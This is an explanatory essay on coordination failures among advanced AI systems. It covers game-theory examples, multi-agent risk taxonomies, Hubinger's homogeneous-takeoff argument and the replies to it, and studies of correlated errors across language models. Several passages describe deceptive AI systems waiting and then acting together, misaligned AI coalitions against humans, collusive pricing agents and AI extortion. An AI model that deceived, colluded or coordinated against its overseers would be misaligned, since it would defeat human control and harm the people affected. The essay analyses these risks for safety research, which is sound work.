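# Coordination failures among advanced AI systems as an existential risk, and how similarity between the systems changes it

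## What it means for AI systems to fail to coordinate

A coordination failure is an outcome that is worse for all the parties than another they could have reached together. For example, two drivers may collide because each guessed wrong about the other's side of the road, or two countries may go to war over a province when both would have done better to split it, given the deaths and expense of war. AI systems can fail in the same ways. The subject has drawn attention in AI safety because many capable systems may soon act at once for different people, firms and states, some of them with influence over markets, power grids or weapons. The question is whether such failures could destroy humanity or make it lose control of its future. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that coordination failures are unlikely because the systems will be nearly alike. Evaluating that claim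 requires some game theory and a careful definition of "alike".

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order. An existential risk is a catastrophic risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. If that happens, the result is an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. A war between AI-run armies that killed 50 million people would be catastrophic but not existential if the survivors could rebuild and still decide what came next. For a coordination failure to be existential, something has to make the outcome irreversible.

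### Many systems, many principals

*Multipolar Scenarios*, by Raemon and Dakara on the AI Alignment Forum, defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed such scenarios in *Superintelligence*. The term is more useful in a slightly narrower sense, where several AI systems or AI-equipped groups hold comparable power and none dominates. If one system, or its owner, gets so far ahead that nobody else's choices matter, the outcome may be terrible, but there is no coordination problem.

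Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, give three reasons to expect many AI agents that interact with one another. Technical progress and publicity keep driving adoption, including in finance and military strategy. Systems that act on their own and adapt as they go have an advantage over systems that wait for a human, so competitors will tend to switch to them. And as the number of these agents grows, they will interact more often. In early 2025, the researchers could already point to groups of agents that traded million-dollar assets and others that recommended actions to commanders in battle. A footnote gives what may be the most basic reason, which is that copying software costs little, so a developer can spread the vast cost of training one model over millions of running instances.

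These are good reasons to expect many AI systems, but weaker reasons to expect many of comparable power, since one company could own most of them. Ownership matters less here, though, than whom each instance works for. A principal is the person, firm or state on whose behalf an AI system acts. A developer that sells access to a model may well sell it to both sides of the same lawsuit, so a world with very few models can contain many principals who disagree about many things.

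### Three games

Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what others choose, and simple games can model how things go wrong between such agents. In each of the three games here, player A picks a row and player B picks a column, at the same time and without talking. The first number in a cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

The simplest is a pure coordination game, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on.

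| | B drives on the left | B drives on the right |
|---|---|---|
| A drives on the left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A drives on the right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both drivers want to use the same side of the road and neither cares which side it is, so their goals do not conflict. They fail when they choose different sides, which happens because each is uncertain what the other will do. If each driver tosses a coin, they fail half the time. A phone call, a law or a shared habit solves the problem completely, and once the habit exists nobody has a reason to break it. Both driving on the left is a Nash equilibrium, meaning a pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Both driving on the right is another, so the drivers need a way to settle on the same one.

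The prisoner's dilemma is a harder case. It is named after a story about two prisoners whom the police question separately, but it describes a race between two AI developers just as well, if "cooperate" means taking time over safety and "defect" means rushing.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting either way, and so does B, so both end up with 1 when both could have had 3. Their goals conflict in part, because each player would most like to exploit the other, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A phone call no longer solves the problem, because each player has a reason to break any promise it makes. They need something that changes the payoffs or ties their choices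 together, such as an enforceable contract. Good evidence that the other player will make the same choice might also be enough, which is why copies of an AI system are an interesting case.

Chicken uses the same four numbers with the two lowest swapped. Two drivers race towards each other, and whoever swerves loses face.

| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
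| A goes straight | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

After the swap, going straight is no longer always the best reply. Against a driver who will certainly go straight, swerving earns 1 and going straight earns 0. So each driver wants the other to believe that it cannot swerve, for instance because it has thrown its steering wheel out of the window. If both throw out the wheel, they crash. The drivers disagree about who should give way, but both consider a crash the worst result.

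If two evenly matched drivers must follow the same plan and each chooses independently, the only equilibrium has each going straight two-thirds of the time. At that rate, swerving and going straight both earn 5/3 on average, so neither driver gains by changing. They crash in four meetings out of nine, and only the crash is a coordination failure in the strict sense. When A goes straight and B swerves, no other outcome is better for both of them, so successful extortion is not a coordination failure, even if it is wrong.

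### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent failures by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate, as in the driving game. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, such as in a market.

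Miscoordination and conflict are failures to cooperate, while collusion is successful cooperation that harms other people. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma can be either beneficial or collusive, depending on how it affects people outside the game. Suppose the players are two pricing programs, "cooperate" means keeping prices high, and "defect" means undercutting the other program. The outcome where each player gets 3 is then a cartel, and the customers, who do not appear in the table, pay the higher prices. Anything that makes AI systems better at reaching that outcome will reduce conflict in some settings and increase collusion in others.

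The taxonomy deliberately leaves out any danger that could arise in essentially the same way with one AI system. That excludes the alignment problem, which is how to get a system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Chin draws a similar line, calling a harm multi-agent only if nobody can trace its cause to a single agent. Alignment still matters, but solving it would not be enough because, as Hammond and colleagues point out, aligning AI agents with different actors will not prevent conflict if those actors' interests diverge.

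Besides the three failures, Hammond and colleagues name seven risk factors that can bring them about:

- Information asymmetries: some agents know things that others do not, which can lead to miscoordination, deception or conflict.
- Network effects: a small change in the agents, or in who connects to whom, can transform the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures: training, and competition for users, can favour agents that behave badly.
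- Destabilising dynamics: agents that keep adapting to one another can create dangerous feedback loops.
- Commitment and trust: agents that cannot make believable promises miss good deals, and agents that can make believable threats can extort.
- Emergent agency: a collection of harmless systems can acquire goals or capabilities that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: groups of agents open up new kinds of attack, such as attacks by swarms.

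These factors are largely independent of what the agents want. Private information, for example, can cause failures between two agents that share a goal as easily as between two rivals. Hammond and colleagues do not claim that the list is exhaustive or that its entries never overlap. They include similarity between systems as a hazard under network effects, where they mention homogeneity and correlated failures, in which several systems fail together for the same reason. When the Cooperative AI Foundation announced the taxonomy in *New Report* (2025), it said that most of these dynamics had not yet emerged.

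### What a panel of experts expects

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to quantify the danger. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts rate risks anonymously over several rounds and may revise their ratings after reading one another's ratings and reasons. The panel had 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. One of the 24 kinds of AI risk they rated was "multi-agent risks". The survey defined these much as Hammond and colleagues would, as conflict or collusion that arises from incentives, together with cascading failures, selection pressures, security vulnerabilities and a lack of shared information and trust. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, and 109 claimed expertise on this one.

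For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to September 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. The experts did this once assuming that governments and companies add no new AI-specific precautions, and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

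The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe if no new precautions are taken. Multi-agent risks were not in the top five for severity. With precautions, the panel still gave every risk at least a 5% chance, and five risks more than 10%. Multi-agent risks were not among those five, so their estimated chance is between 5% and 10%.

That range may understate how much coordination failure worried the panel, because the survey put races between AI developers under a separate heading, "competitive dynamics". The panel estimated the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics at 16.6% without new precautions (95% interval 12.0% to 21.6%) and 7% with them, one of the largest drops in the study. Such a race is also a prisoner's dilemma, but with more than two players. Saeri and colleagues explain it as a collective-action problem, in which a developer that slows down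 to invest in safety loses ground to its competitors while the benefit goes to society at large.

The experts' written comments show why a single figure is hard to give. One called multi-agent systems "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own". If so, the figures for cyberattacks and misalignment already include part of the danger. Another worried less about a sudden takeoff by the first human-level AI than about many interoperating agents whose coordination and speed exceed what humans can oversee, which is a fear of too much coordination. A third expected people to lose track of millions of interacting agents while depending on them too heavily to switch them off. This last worry comes closest to an existential one because people could not reverse the mistake.

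There are reasons to discount the numbers. Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than their peers, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than skilled forecasters do. More importantly, a $100 billion loss is far short of the end of humanity. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with stricter definitions of catastrophe, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. Although neither estimates existential risk, the Delphi study and *Expert Survey* (2025) are both decent evidence that informed people take multi-agent failures seriously. *Expert Survey* ranked research priorities in AI reliability and security, and work on multi-agent interactions consistently placed high.

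### Five ways for two systems to be alike

Whether similarity helps AI systems coordinate depends on how they are similar. Two systems can be alike in at least five respects, and being alike in one does not guarantee that they are alike in the others.

Structural similarity between AI systems is similarity in their weights, architecture and training. Weights are the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts, and two instances of one model have the same weights. Systems with different weights can still have been trained on much the same data with much the same methods, which can leave them with the same gaps in knowledge.

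Two AI systems can have the same goals, meaning they are trying to bring about the same state of the world. They can also share a way of deciding, a procedure that leads from goals and beliefs to an action. Sharing a way of deciding doesn't by itself prevent coordination failures. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who both reason that defecting gives a better result whatever the other does will both defect, and each will do worse than if both had cooperated. Finally, two systems can be in the same situation, with the same information, resources and role. An instance that has just read a confidential email is in a different situation from one that has not, and neither can predict the other just by asking what it would do itself.

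Two AI systems with identical weights can still fail to coordinate when they pursue opposing goals. For example, a house seller and a buyer might each hire an instance of the same model to negotiate. The seller will take anything above $300,000 and the buyer will pay up to $340,000, so any price in between suits both. But the seller's agent tries to push the price up and the buyer's agent tries to push it down. If one holds out for $335,000 and the other for $305,000, the sale collapses and both clients lose out. This is a bargaining failure, in which negotiations break down even though there was a deal that every party preferred to no deal.

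The two agents might even have received exactly the same instruction, "get the best deal for your client." Their goals would still conflict, because "your client" refers to a different person in each case. Philosophers call such an expression indexical. Its reference, like that of "I" or "here", depends on who says it and where. Indexical preferences are preferences that refer to oneself or one's own principal. If *x*<sub>A</sub> and *x*<sub>B</sub> are the gains of the two clients, agent A maximises *x*<sub>A</sub> and agent B maximises *x*<sub>B</sub>. Had both agents wanted the largest total gain, *x*<sub>A</sub> + *x*<sub>B</sub>, they would have had no quarrel over price, since the price only moves money from one client to the other and any sale beats no sale.

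Advanced AI systems might seek the greatest total benefit for all parties, or each might serve only its own client. An agent that cares about the total may negotiate poorly from its client's point of view, and clients will notice. An agent that serves its client faithfully takes on the client's disputes as well as its interests. To that extent, making AI systems more loyal to their clients makes the goals of two copies of the same model less alike whenever their clients are at odds.

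## The argument that similar AI systems will coordinate easily

Hubinger made his argument in 2020, when he was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI alignment. It concerns the takeoff, the period in which AI systems become powerful enough to transform the world. Hubinger called a takeoff homogeneous if the systems people deploy during it are much alike, above all in how well aligned they are. MIRI summarised his view as being that the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems, which can do most intellectual work as well as a person, will probably be very similar to one another.

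A homogeneous takeoff can be fast or slow, and it doesn't require one AI or one company to dominate. Hubinger thought it quite plausible that many organisations would gradually build and use AI systems with basically the same structure and alignment. His argument therefore applies to multipolar scenarios, where coordination matters.

### Five reasons to expect similar systems

Running a model costs far less than training it. Suppose that training a model occupies a data centre for three months, and that the same data centre can then immediately run 100,000 copies of it. Training a separate model for each job would take another three months every time, so the developer will adapt the model it already has. Hubinger expected this even if AI took the form of many specialised services, because developers would make most of them by fine-tuning an existing model (training it further for a particular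 task).

Training an advanced AI system also costs more than renting or licensing one, so most organisations will use a copy of the first such system instead of building a competing one.

A government that distrusts a rival's AI may insist on building its own, but Hubinger expected it to copy whatever had worked for the rival. In a later interview he imagined a country about to spend one per cent of its GDP on a single training run. If the rival had succeeded with transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, the country would not risk that much money on an older type. Hubinger also thought copying would be feasible, because a developer can guard a model's weights but can hardly keep the general method secret when any employee who leaves can explain it.

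Hubinger's next reason is that alignment would pass from one generation of AI to the next. Developers will use their first advanced system to help build its successors, and if it is good at alignment work, the successors should have similar alignment. Developers who don't do this will probably still use similar techniques or fine-tune the old system into the new one.

Eventually, building an equivalent of the first advanced system will become cheap enough for small and reckless groups. Hubinger expected the leading systems to be so far ahead by then that a reckless group's AI would not pose an existential threat.

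One reader of Hubinger's argument found support for it in the history of warplanes. Nearly all First World War fighters were cloth-covered biplanes, and nearly all Second World War fighters were metal monoplanes. The British Spitfire, the German Me 109 and the Japanese Zero each had its advantages, but their differences were small compared with what they shared. Another reader countered with the Manhattan Project, which developed two atomic bomb designs at once because its scientists weren't sure which would work. That is a weak counterexample, because Hubinger's point about copying applies once somebody has succeeded.

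The warplanes are good evidence that competitors end up with similar designs, but they fit poorly with the claim that similar systems coordinate easily. The Spitfire and the Me 109 were alike partly because both had to win the same battles, and their similarity did nothing to stop the fighting. If rival states copy each other's AI for the same reason, the most similar systems may belong to the states most hostile to each other.

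### From similarity to coordination

Hubinger didn't set out his reasoning as a formal argument, but it fits into seven steps:

1. Most advanced AI systems will be copies, fine-tuned versions or close imitations of the first one.
2. Systems that developers build in nearly the same way are aligned to nearly the same degree.
3. So, at any given time, either nearly all deployed systems are aligned or nearly all are misaligned (from 1 and 2).
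4. AI systems with very similar structures can coordinate with one another easily.
5. So the deployed systems can coordinate with one another easily (from 1 and 4).
6. Systems that can coordinate easily will rarely fail so badly that they cause an existential catastrophe.
7. So existential catastrophes from coordination failures between AI systems are unlikely (from 5 and 6).

Hubinger drew four consequences from a homogeneous takeoff:

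- Aligned and misaligned AI systems are unlikely to exist at the same time, so humans with aligned AI are unlikely to lose to a coalition of misaligned AI.
- AI systems will cooperate easily, which makes existential catastrophes from coordination failures, and extreme suffering from bargaining failures, relatively unlikely.
- Humanity is unlikely to get a warning from a limited incident of AI deception, because deceptive systems could wait and then act together.
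- The alignment of the first advanced system is critical even if progress is slow, because it will largely determine the alignment of the systems that follow.

He made an exception for acausal trade, in which agents that cannot communicate cooperate by reasoning about what the others will do.

The reassuring claim about coordination failures and the alarming claim about deception both depend on the assumption that similar systems coordinate easily. Someone who doubts that assumption has less reason to accept either claim.

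Hubinger's only support for the assumption was that the systems would have very similar structures, and perhaps nearly all the same weights. That is enough in simple cases like the driving game, where the two systems only need to choose the same side of the road. Two copies that have the same information and reason in the same way will do so. But in the house sale, having identical weights doesn't determine which price the two agents should settle on, or give either of them a reason to accept less.

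### Alike in what?

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that it makes little sense to call a takeoff homogeneous without saying in what respect. He expected AI systems to use similar algorithms but very different fine-tuning data, which would vary by task. He argued that the low cost of copies, the advantages of buying and the habit of imitation all support similarity in algorithms, and that Hubinger had then assumed similar algorithms would bring similar alignment. Shah thought alignment would depend heavily on fine-tuning. Developers were already fine-tuning GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, for many different purposes.

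Hubinger replied that fine-tuning matters only up to a point. On his view, a sufficiently general system can already do all the tasks that people will want from it, and fine-tuning just selects one. Suppose one company fine-tunes a model to give tax advice and another fine-tunes the same model to write software. Both versions will keep the original model's objective, whether that is to do the tasks people give it or something else that it pursues regardless of the task.

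Shah asked whether this was true of GPT-3 and, if not, what would change as models became more advanced. Hubinger answered that an advanced model would probably be a "relatively coherent mesa-optimizer", though he felt pretty uncertain. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, which may differ from the one its developers trained it on. Shah doubted that models would become like this. The disagreement about alignment therefore depends on how future models will work internally, and Hubinger's economic reasons don't settle it.

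Shah did expect AI systems to end up with similar alignment, but only because people would work to align them. This reason is narrower than Hubinger's. It suggests that most systems will be aligned if the work succeeds, but not that they will all fail together if some developers take less care than others.

Several other readers questioned whether alignment would be so uniform. One asked what would happen if the first developer spent money on alignment that did nothing for the system's everyday performance, and a second developer skipped that work to save money. Hubinger answered that nearly everyone wants an AI that does what they intend, and that copying the existing method would be the cheapest and safest way to get one. In the interview he added that he wasn't sure a developer could separate the alignment work from the rest of the training.

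Another reader described how a mixture could arise without anybody skimping. Suppose developers know how to align language models but not agents that learn by trial and error to maximise a reward. Companies might use the language models as chatbots and the agents to make business decisions, because each is better suited to that use. If one of the agents went rogue, humans and their aligned language models would face an AI very unlike them. Hubinger's point about fine-tuning would rule this out only if both kinds of system came from the same general model.

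Shah also saw a tension in the claim that the first system's alignment will determine that of every other system. If people can notice problems and correct them in later systems, those systems should be better aligned than earlier ones. Hubinger replied that organisations often copy a method even after others have shown that it has safety problems. Organisations can behave this way, but then similarity over time depends on how people react to failures.

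### Humans are alike and still fight

Shah objected that the argument about coordination proves too much. Humans are structurally very similar to one another, so the same reasoning would imply that they seldom fight wars or let good deals fall through, which is plainly false.

One response is that AI systems will be far more similar to one another than people are, but Shah expected them to be less similar. In a later exchange about deception, he pointed out that most of Hubinger's reasons for expecting AI systems to be similar have counterparts in human history. Evolution took a very long time to produce the first humans, and each later human is a near copy with small changes. Parents usually try to make their children behave as they do. All humans also grow up in fairly similar environments, while AI systems train for very different tasks, such as predicting protein structures (AlphaFold)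 and predicting text (GPT-3).

Shah's comparison works well for varied AI systems, but less well for millions of instances that share every weight, because no two people are that alike. Hubinger replied that he expected AI systems to be much more homogeneous than humans, which is surely right for copies of a single model.

Shah also objected that even literally identical systems could come into conflict because of indexical preferences. In the house sale, for example, each agent serves its own client.

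This objection also shows that "equally aligned" is ambiguous. Suppose that two hostile governments each have an AI that faithfully does what its own government wants. The systems are aligned to the same degree, but each may be planning to defeat the other. Equally well-aligned systems can therefore still come into conflict because they are aligned with different parties.

### Hubinger's reply

Hubinger accepted that AI systems would have indexical preferences, at least to the extent that they were aligned with human users who had them. His main point was that humans with aligned AI should never have to bargain with a misaligned AI, because aligned and misaligned AI would not exist at the same time. He thought most of the danger in bargaining came from such encounters. Different groups of humans, each with its own aligned AI, would still have to bargain with one another, but he expected this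 to be much less risky, partly because humans are less likely than a misaligned AI to carry out "crazy threats".

Shah said this made sense. He had been thinking of the kind of risk that arises when humans fully control a dangerous technology such as nuclear weapons, and he agreed that misaligned AI would make the risk worse.

The reply uses the claim that aligned and misaligned systems won't coexist to rule out what Hubinger considered the worst conflicts. This is a different argument from the original one, and it doesn't show that similar systems coordinate easily. Even if aligned and misaligned systems won't coexist, two possibilities remain.

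One possibility is that nearly all the advanced systems are misaligned. They could still have different goals, since there are many ways to be misaligned. Shah asked why their goals would match, and Hubinger gave several reasons. Exact copies will have the same goals unless those goals are highly indexical, and even then he expected the copies to cooperate quite effectively. A deceptive AI that helps to build its successors can give them its own goals. Fine-tuning should mostly preserve a model's existing goals. Developers who repeat a training process should get similar results, because training favours goals that are simple or quick to compute.

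Another reader thought that a failure of this kind would produce more or less random goals, which would make two misaligned systems unlikely to agree. Hubinger's view is at least as plausible for systems from the same training process, although he offered no experiment to support it. In any case, coordination between misaligned systems would do little to ensure humanity's survival, because they could use it against people.

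If instead nearly all the systems are aligned with their own principals, the conflicts that remain are human ones, with AI on each side. In the interview, Hubinger called these standard human coordination problems and hoped that ordinary politics could mostly solve them. He said that the world got through the Cold War without a nuclear war, "but it was close". He thought politics could work only if humans stay in control, and that most existential risk comes from failing to solve the technical problem of alignment.

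That ranking of dangers is reasonable, but it gives limited reassurance about coordination failures, because a risk can be much smaller than the risk from misaligned AI and still be large. Aligned systems might even fight when their overseers would not want them to, for example because their designers had settled on an architecture that couldn't make believable promises. If the Cold War is the best comparison for the remaining risk, the danger could be great even if conflict is "relatively unlikely".

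### How similarity could help agents with different goals

Jesse Clifton, who studies conflict between AI systems, asked Hubinger how similar architectures or weights would help agents that want different things. His own guess was that similarity does reduce the risk of bargaining failure, though he wasn't sure by how much. He suggested four channels through which it could affect bargaining:

- Easier verification: similar agents may find it easier to check one another's claims and promises, but this can make threats more believable too.
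- Shared priors and fairness norms: similar agents may start with the same expectations and the same idea of a fair deal, unless their principals tune them differently.
- Common adoption of safeguards: some protections work only if every bargainer uses them, which is more likely if all the systems have a common origin.
- Correlated success or failure: whatever makes one system bargain well or badly may be present in all of them.

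These suggestions are more useful than a general appeal to similarity because each describes something researchers could look for. They also show why the effect could be helpful or harmful. If a seller can prove that a rival buyer has offered $330,000, a deal is easier to reach, but if an extortionist can prove that it will carry out its threat, extortion becomes more profitable.

Verification may also depend less on similarity than on the fact that AI systems are software. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, from the research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk, suggests that an AGI could let its counterparts inspect copies of it until they understood what it had committed itself to do. Two quite different systems could do this, although similar systems might find the inspection easier. The organisation still sees reasons why AGIs might fight, including strategic pressures early in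 their development.

Clifton's worry about tuning is especially important because principals have most reason to tune their agents where their interests clash. A company that finds its negotiating agent has the same idea of a fair price as everyone else's may train it to ask for more. If its competitors do the same, the agents could stop sharing an idea of fairness while remaining almost identical in other ways. Hubinger replied that such a contest would be between humans with AI assistants, which he expected to go much better than a contest with a misaligned AI. That reply compares two kinds of conflict but doesn't show that the assistants' similarity would help resolve either.

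### Which steps hold up

The prediction that many AI systems will have similar basic designs is the best-supported part of the argument. It is most convincing when customers buy copies from the same developer. Rivals who build their own systems may imitate the leader's methods, but they could use different data and train their systems to serve different interests.

Judging the prediction that similarly designed systems will be similarly aligned requires evidence about fine-tuning. If developers can fine-tune one well-behaved model into both trustworthy and untrustworthy versions, aligned and misaligned systems could coexist despite their common origin. Hubinger would then also lose his main answer to Shah, because humans with aligned AI might have to bargain with misaligned AI.

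Similar structure does not guarantee easy coordination, because even perfect copies can work for opposing principals. Similarity can still help systems that already share a goal, and it might help systems with different goals through the channels that Clifton described. Researchers could measure its effect on conflict by giving pairs of agents the same opposing interests and varying only how similar the agents are. If copies of one model reached no more deals than agents built from unrelated models, structural similarity would be doing little to prevent bargaining failure. If they reached many more, the results would give Hubinger's conclusion support that his original argument lacked, at least for the kinds of bargain tested.

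## How alike AI systems are in practice

Hubinger predicted in 2020 that most advanced AI systems would be copies, fine-tuned versions or close imitations of the first one. By 2026 researchers had hundreds of models to compare, and rival models behaved more alike than their separate origins would suggest. However, these rivals don't share weights, and there is little evidence that they share goals.

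### Who has the same weights

Many companies sell AI models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 language models from 21 providers through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) used the same service to question 105 models, including 53 from leading American developers and 27 from Chinese ones. Several companies have paid for the expensive training runs that Hubinger expected most organisations to avoid.

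There are probably fewer separately trained models than these counts suggest, because some companies fine-tune a base model that somebody else trained. (A base model is the result of the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a network learns to predict huge amounts of text.) Kim, Garg and colleagues noted in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that one leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, listed more than 2,000 models, and many of those are variants of the same published base models.

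Connections between models aren't always public. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The figure was 97% for two Llama models from Meta, one of which was based on the other. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the Google and Writer models, but a common origin seems the most likely explanation.

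How often two AI agents share weights also depends on how customers divide among the models. Suppose four models run 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of all agents. Two agents picked at random then share weights with probability 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30, so even with so few models, 70% of random meetings would be between agents with different weights. In practice, agents don't meet at random. Two departments of one company may well use the same supplier, but two hostile governments probably won't. Agents are therefore least likely to share weights where a failure to coordinate could start a war.

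### Agreement beyond chance

Models with different weights can still behave alike. The obvious test is to set two models the same exam and count how often they agree, but two good models will agree often just because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a standard formula that corrects for this:

agreement beyond chance = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

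The expected agreement is how often two models with the same accuracies would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. If two models each get 90 out of 100 questions right, both would be expected to be right on about 81 questions (0.9 × 0.9) and both wrong on about one (0.1 × 0.1), so the expected agreement is 0.82. If they are actually both right on 86 questions and both wrong on 6, the observed agreement is 0.92, and the formula gives (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.56. A result of 0 means the models agree no more than chance predicts, and 1 means they always agree.

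This version counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they differ, while Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, counts them only when they match. If each question has four options and the models gave the same wrong answer on 4 of their 6 shared failures, the observed agreement drops to 0.90, the expected agreement drops to about 0.813, and the result is 0.46. CAPA also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so two models that rank different options first by a narrow margin still count as fairly similar.

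Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group from other developers, so that similarities between models from the same developer wouldn't inflate the result. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models fine-tuned to follow instructions.

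### Shared mistakes

Kim and colleagues used a simpler measure, how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Their first exam had 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, so wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time. Pairs drawn from 71 models matched 60% of the time. On a second exam of 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the chance rate was 13%, and pairs drawn from 349 models matched 42% of the time. Sharing a developer raised the match rate on this exam by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. Accurate models matched more often even when they shared neither developer nor architecture.

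Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are more attractive than others. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Australia is more likely to say Sydney than Perth, and two people who both say Sydney need not have learned it from the same teacher. This effect may be strong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because it was attractive. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) proposes a better baseline, which is how often other models that miss the same question choose the same wrong answer as each other.

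Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, made a similar correction and reached a very different result. (Nikhil Garg worked on both this study and Kim's.) They estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each answer option, then asked how much agreement was left over. In their formula, the probability that model *j* handles option *i* correctly is

P(correct) = Φ(*a*<sub>i</sub>*θ*<sub>j</sub> + *d*<sub>i</sub>)

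Here *θ*<sub>j</sub> is the model's ability, *d*<sub>i</sub> is how easy the option is, *a*<sub>i</sub> is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ turns the total into a probability. Most of the excess agreement that Kim and Goel had measured disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

This result is weaker evidence against similarity than it appears, because the correction can hide the similarity it is supposed to measure. If all the models being analysed miss a question because of a common gap in their training, the formula treats the question as difficult. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models looked almost independent, but their similarity reappeared as models from other companies were added. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible formula can explain away any pattern of agreement. In the Hugging Face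 data, they still found that models clustered by who had made them and how, and concluded that some real similarity remained.

A hospital that wants to know whether its backup system will fail at the same time as its main one can ignore this dispute, since the effect is the same whether the cause is a difficult case or similar training. The dispute matters more when an AI agent predicts another agent's choices from what it would do itself. Agreement on easy questions is weak evidence for that prediction, so the corrected figures are the better guide.

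Later studies, which didn't correct for difficulty in this way, suggest that sharing a developer has little effect on how strongly leading models' errors correlate. Chen measured an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different companies on a mix of benchmarks. On a harder benchmark, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports on models judging which of two answers was better. Leading models from different companies had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one (a model whose weights anyone can download) was only 0.07.

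How alike two models are also depends heavily on the task, so a single number for it would be misleading. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, with 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. Earlier research, using different questions, usually found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini on 62 other tasks, where several other models correlated with one another at 0.90.

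Comparing models in pairs can also underestimate how often they all fail on the same problem. Chen gave 330 maths problems to all 67 models, and every model failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. The rate expected from the pairwise correlations was about 2.1%. The size of this excess is uncertain, because 17 is a small number and a mistake in the answer key would mark correct answers wrong for every model.

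### Answers to open questions

Exam questions have right answers, which makes models' responses more alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 requests that have many good answers, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. They gave each model each request 50 times and reported detailed results for 25 models. To compare two responses, they used a program that converts texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers, then scored how similar the lists were. Responses from a single model had an average similarity above 0.8 on 79% of the requests. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases.

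Jiang and colleagues noted that responses to unrelated requests had similarity scores between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, objected that any two descriptions of an iPhone case will resemble each other more than a description and a poem. They measured pairs of responses that answered the same request with different ideas. Their typical similarity was about 0.7, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the similarity remains under the fairer comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues left open whether the hivemind is real, because nobody had collected human answers to the same requests.

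Parikh's census asked AI models for single words and counted exact matches, which avoided the problem of scoring similarity. It put 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to each model eight times. Oak made up 95% of the trees named. When asked to pick any word at all, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Models that didn't give the most common answer usually agreed on the second choice. For example, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard.

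People's answers are much less uniform. In an older survey of American students, 31% named oak first. Across the 20 categories in both the survey and the census, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. The gap is large, though the students had a slightly different task because they were listing as many examples as they could.

This similarity helps in pure coordination games. If two agents had to name the same tree without talking, and each answered as the models in the census did, both would say oak about 90% of the time (0.95²), compared with about 10% for two of the students. The models came from rival companies and weren't trying to match, so this kind of similarity doesn't require identical weights.

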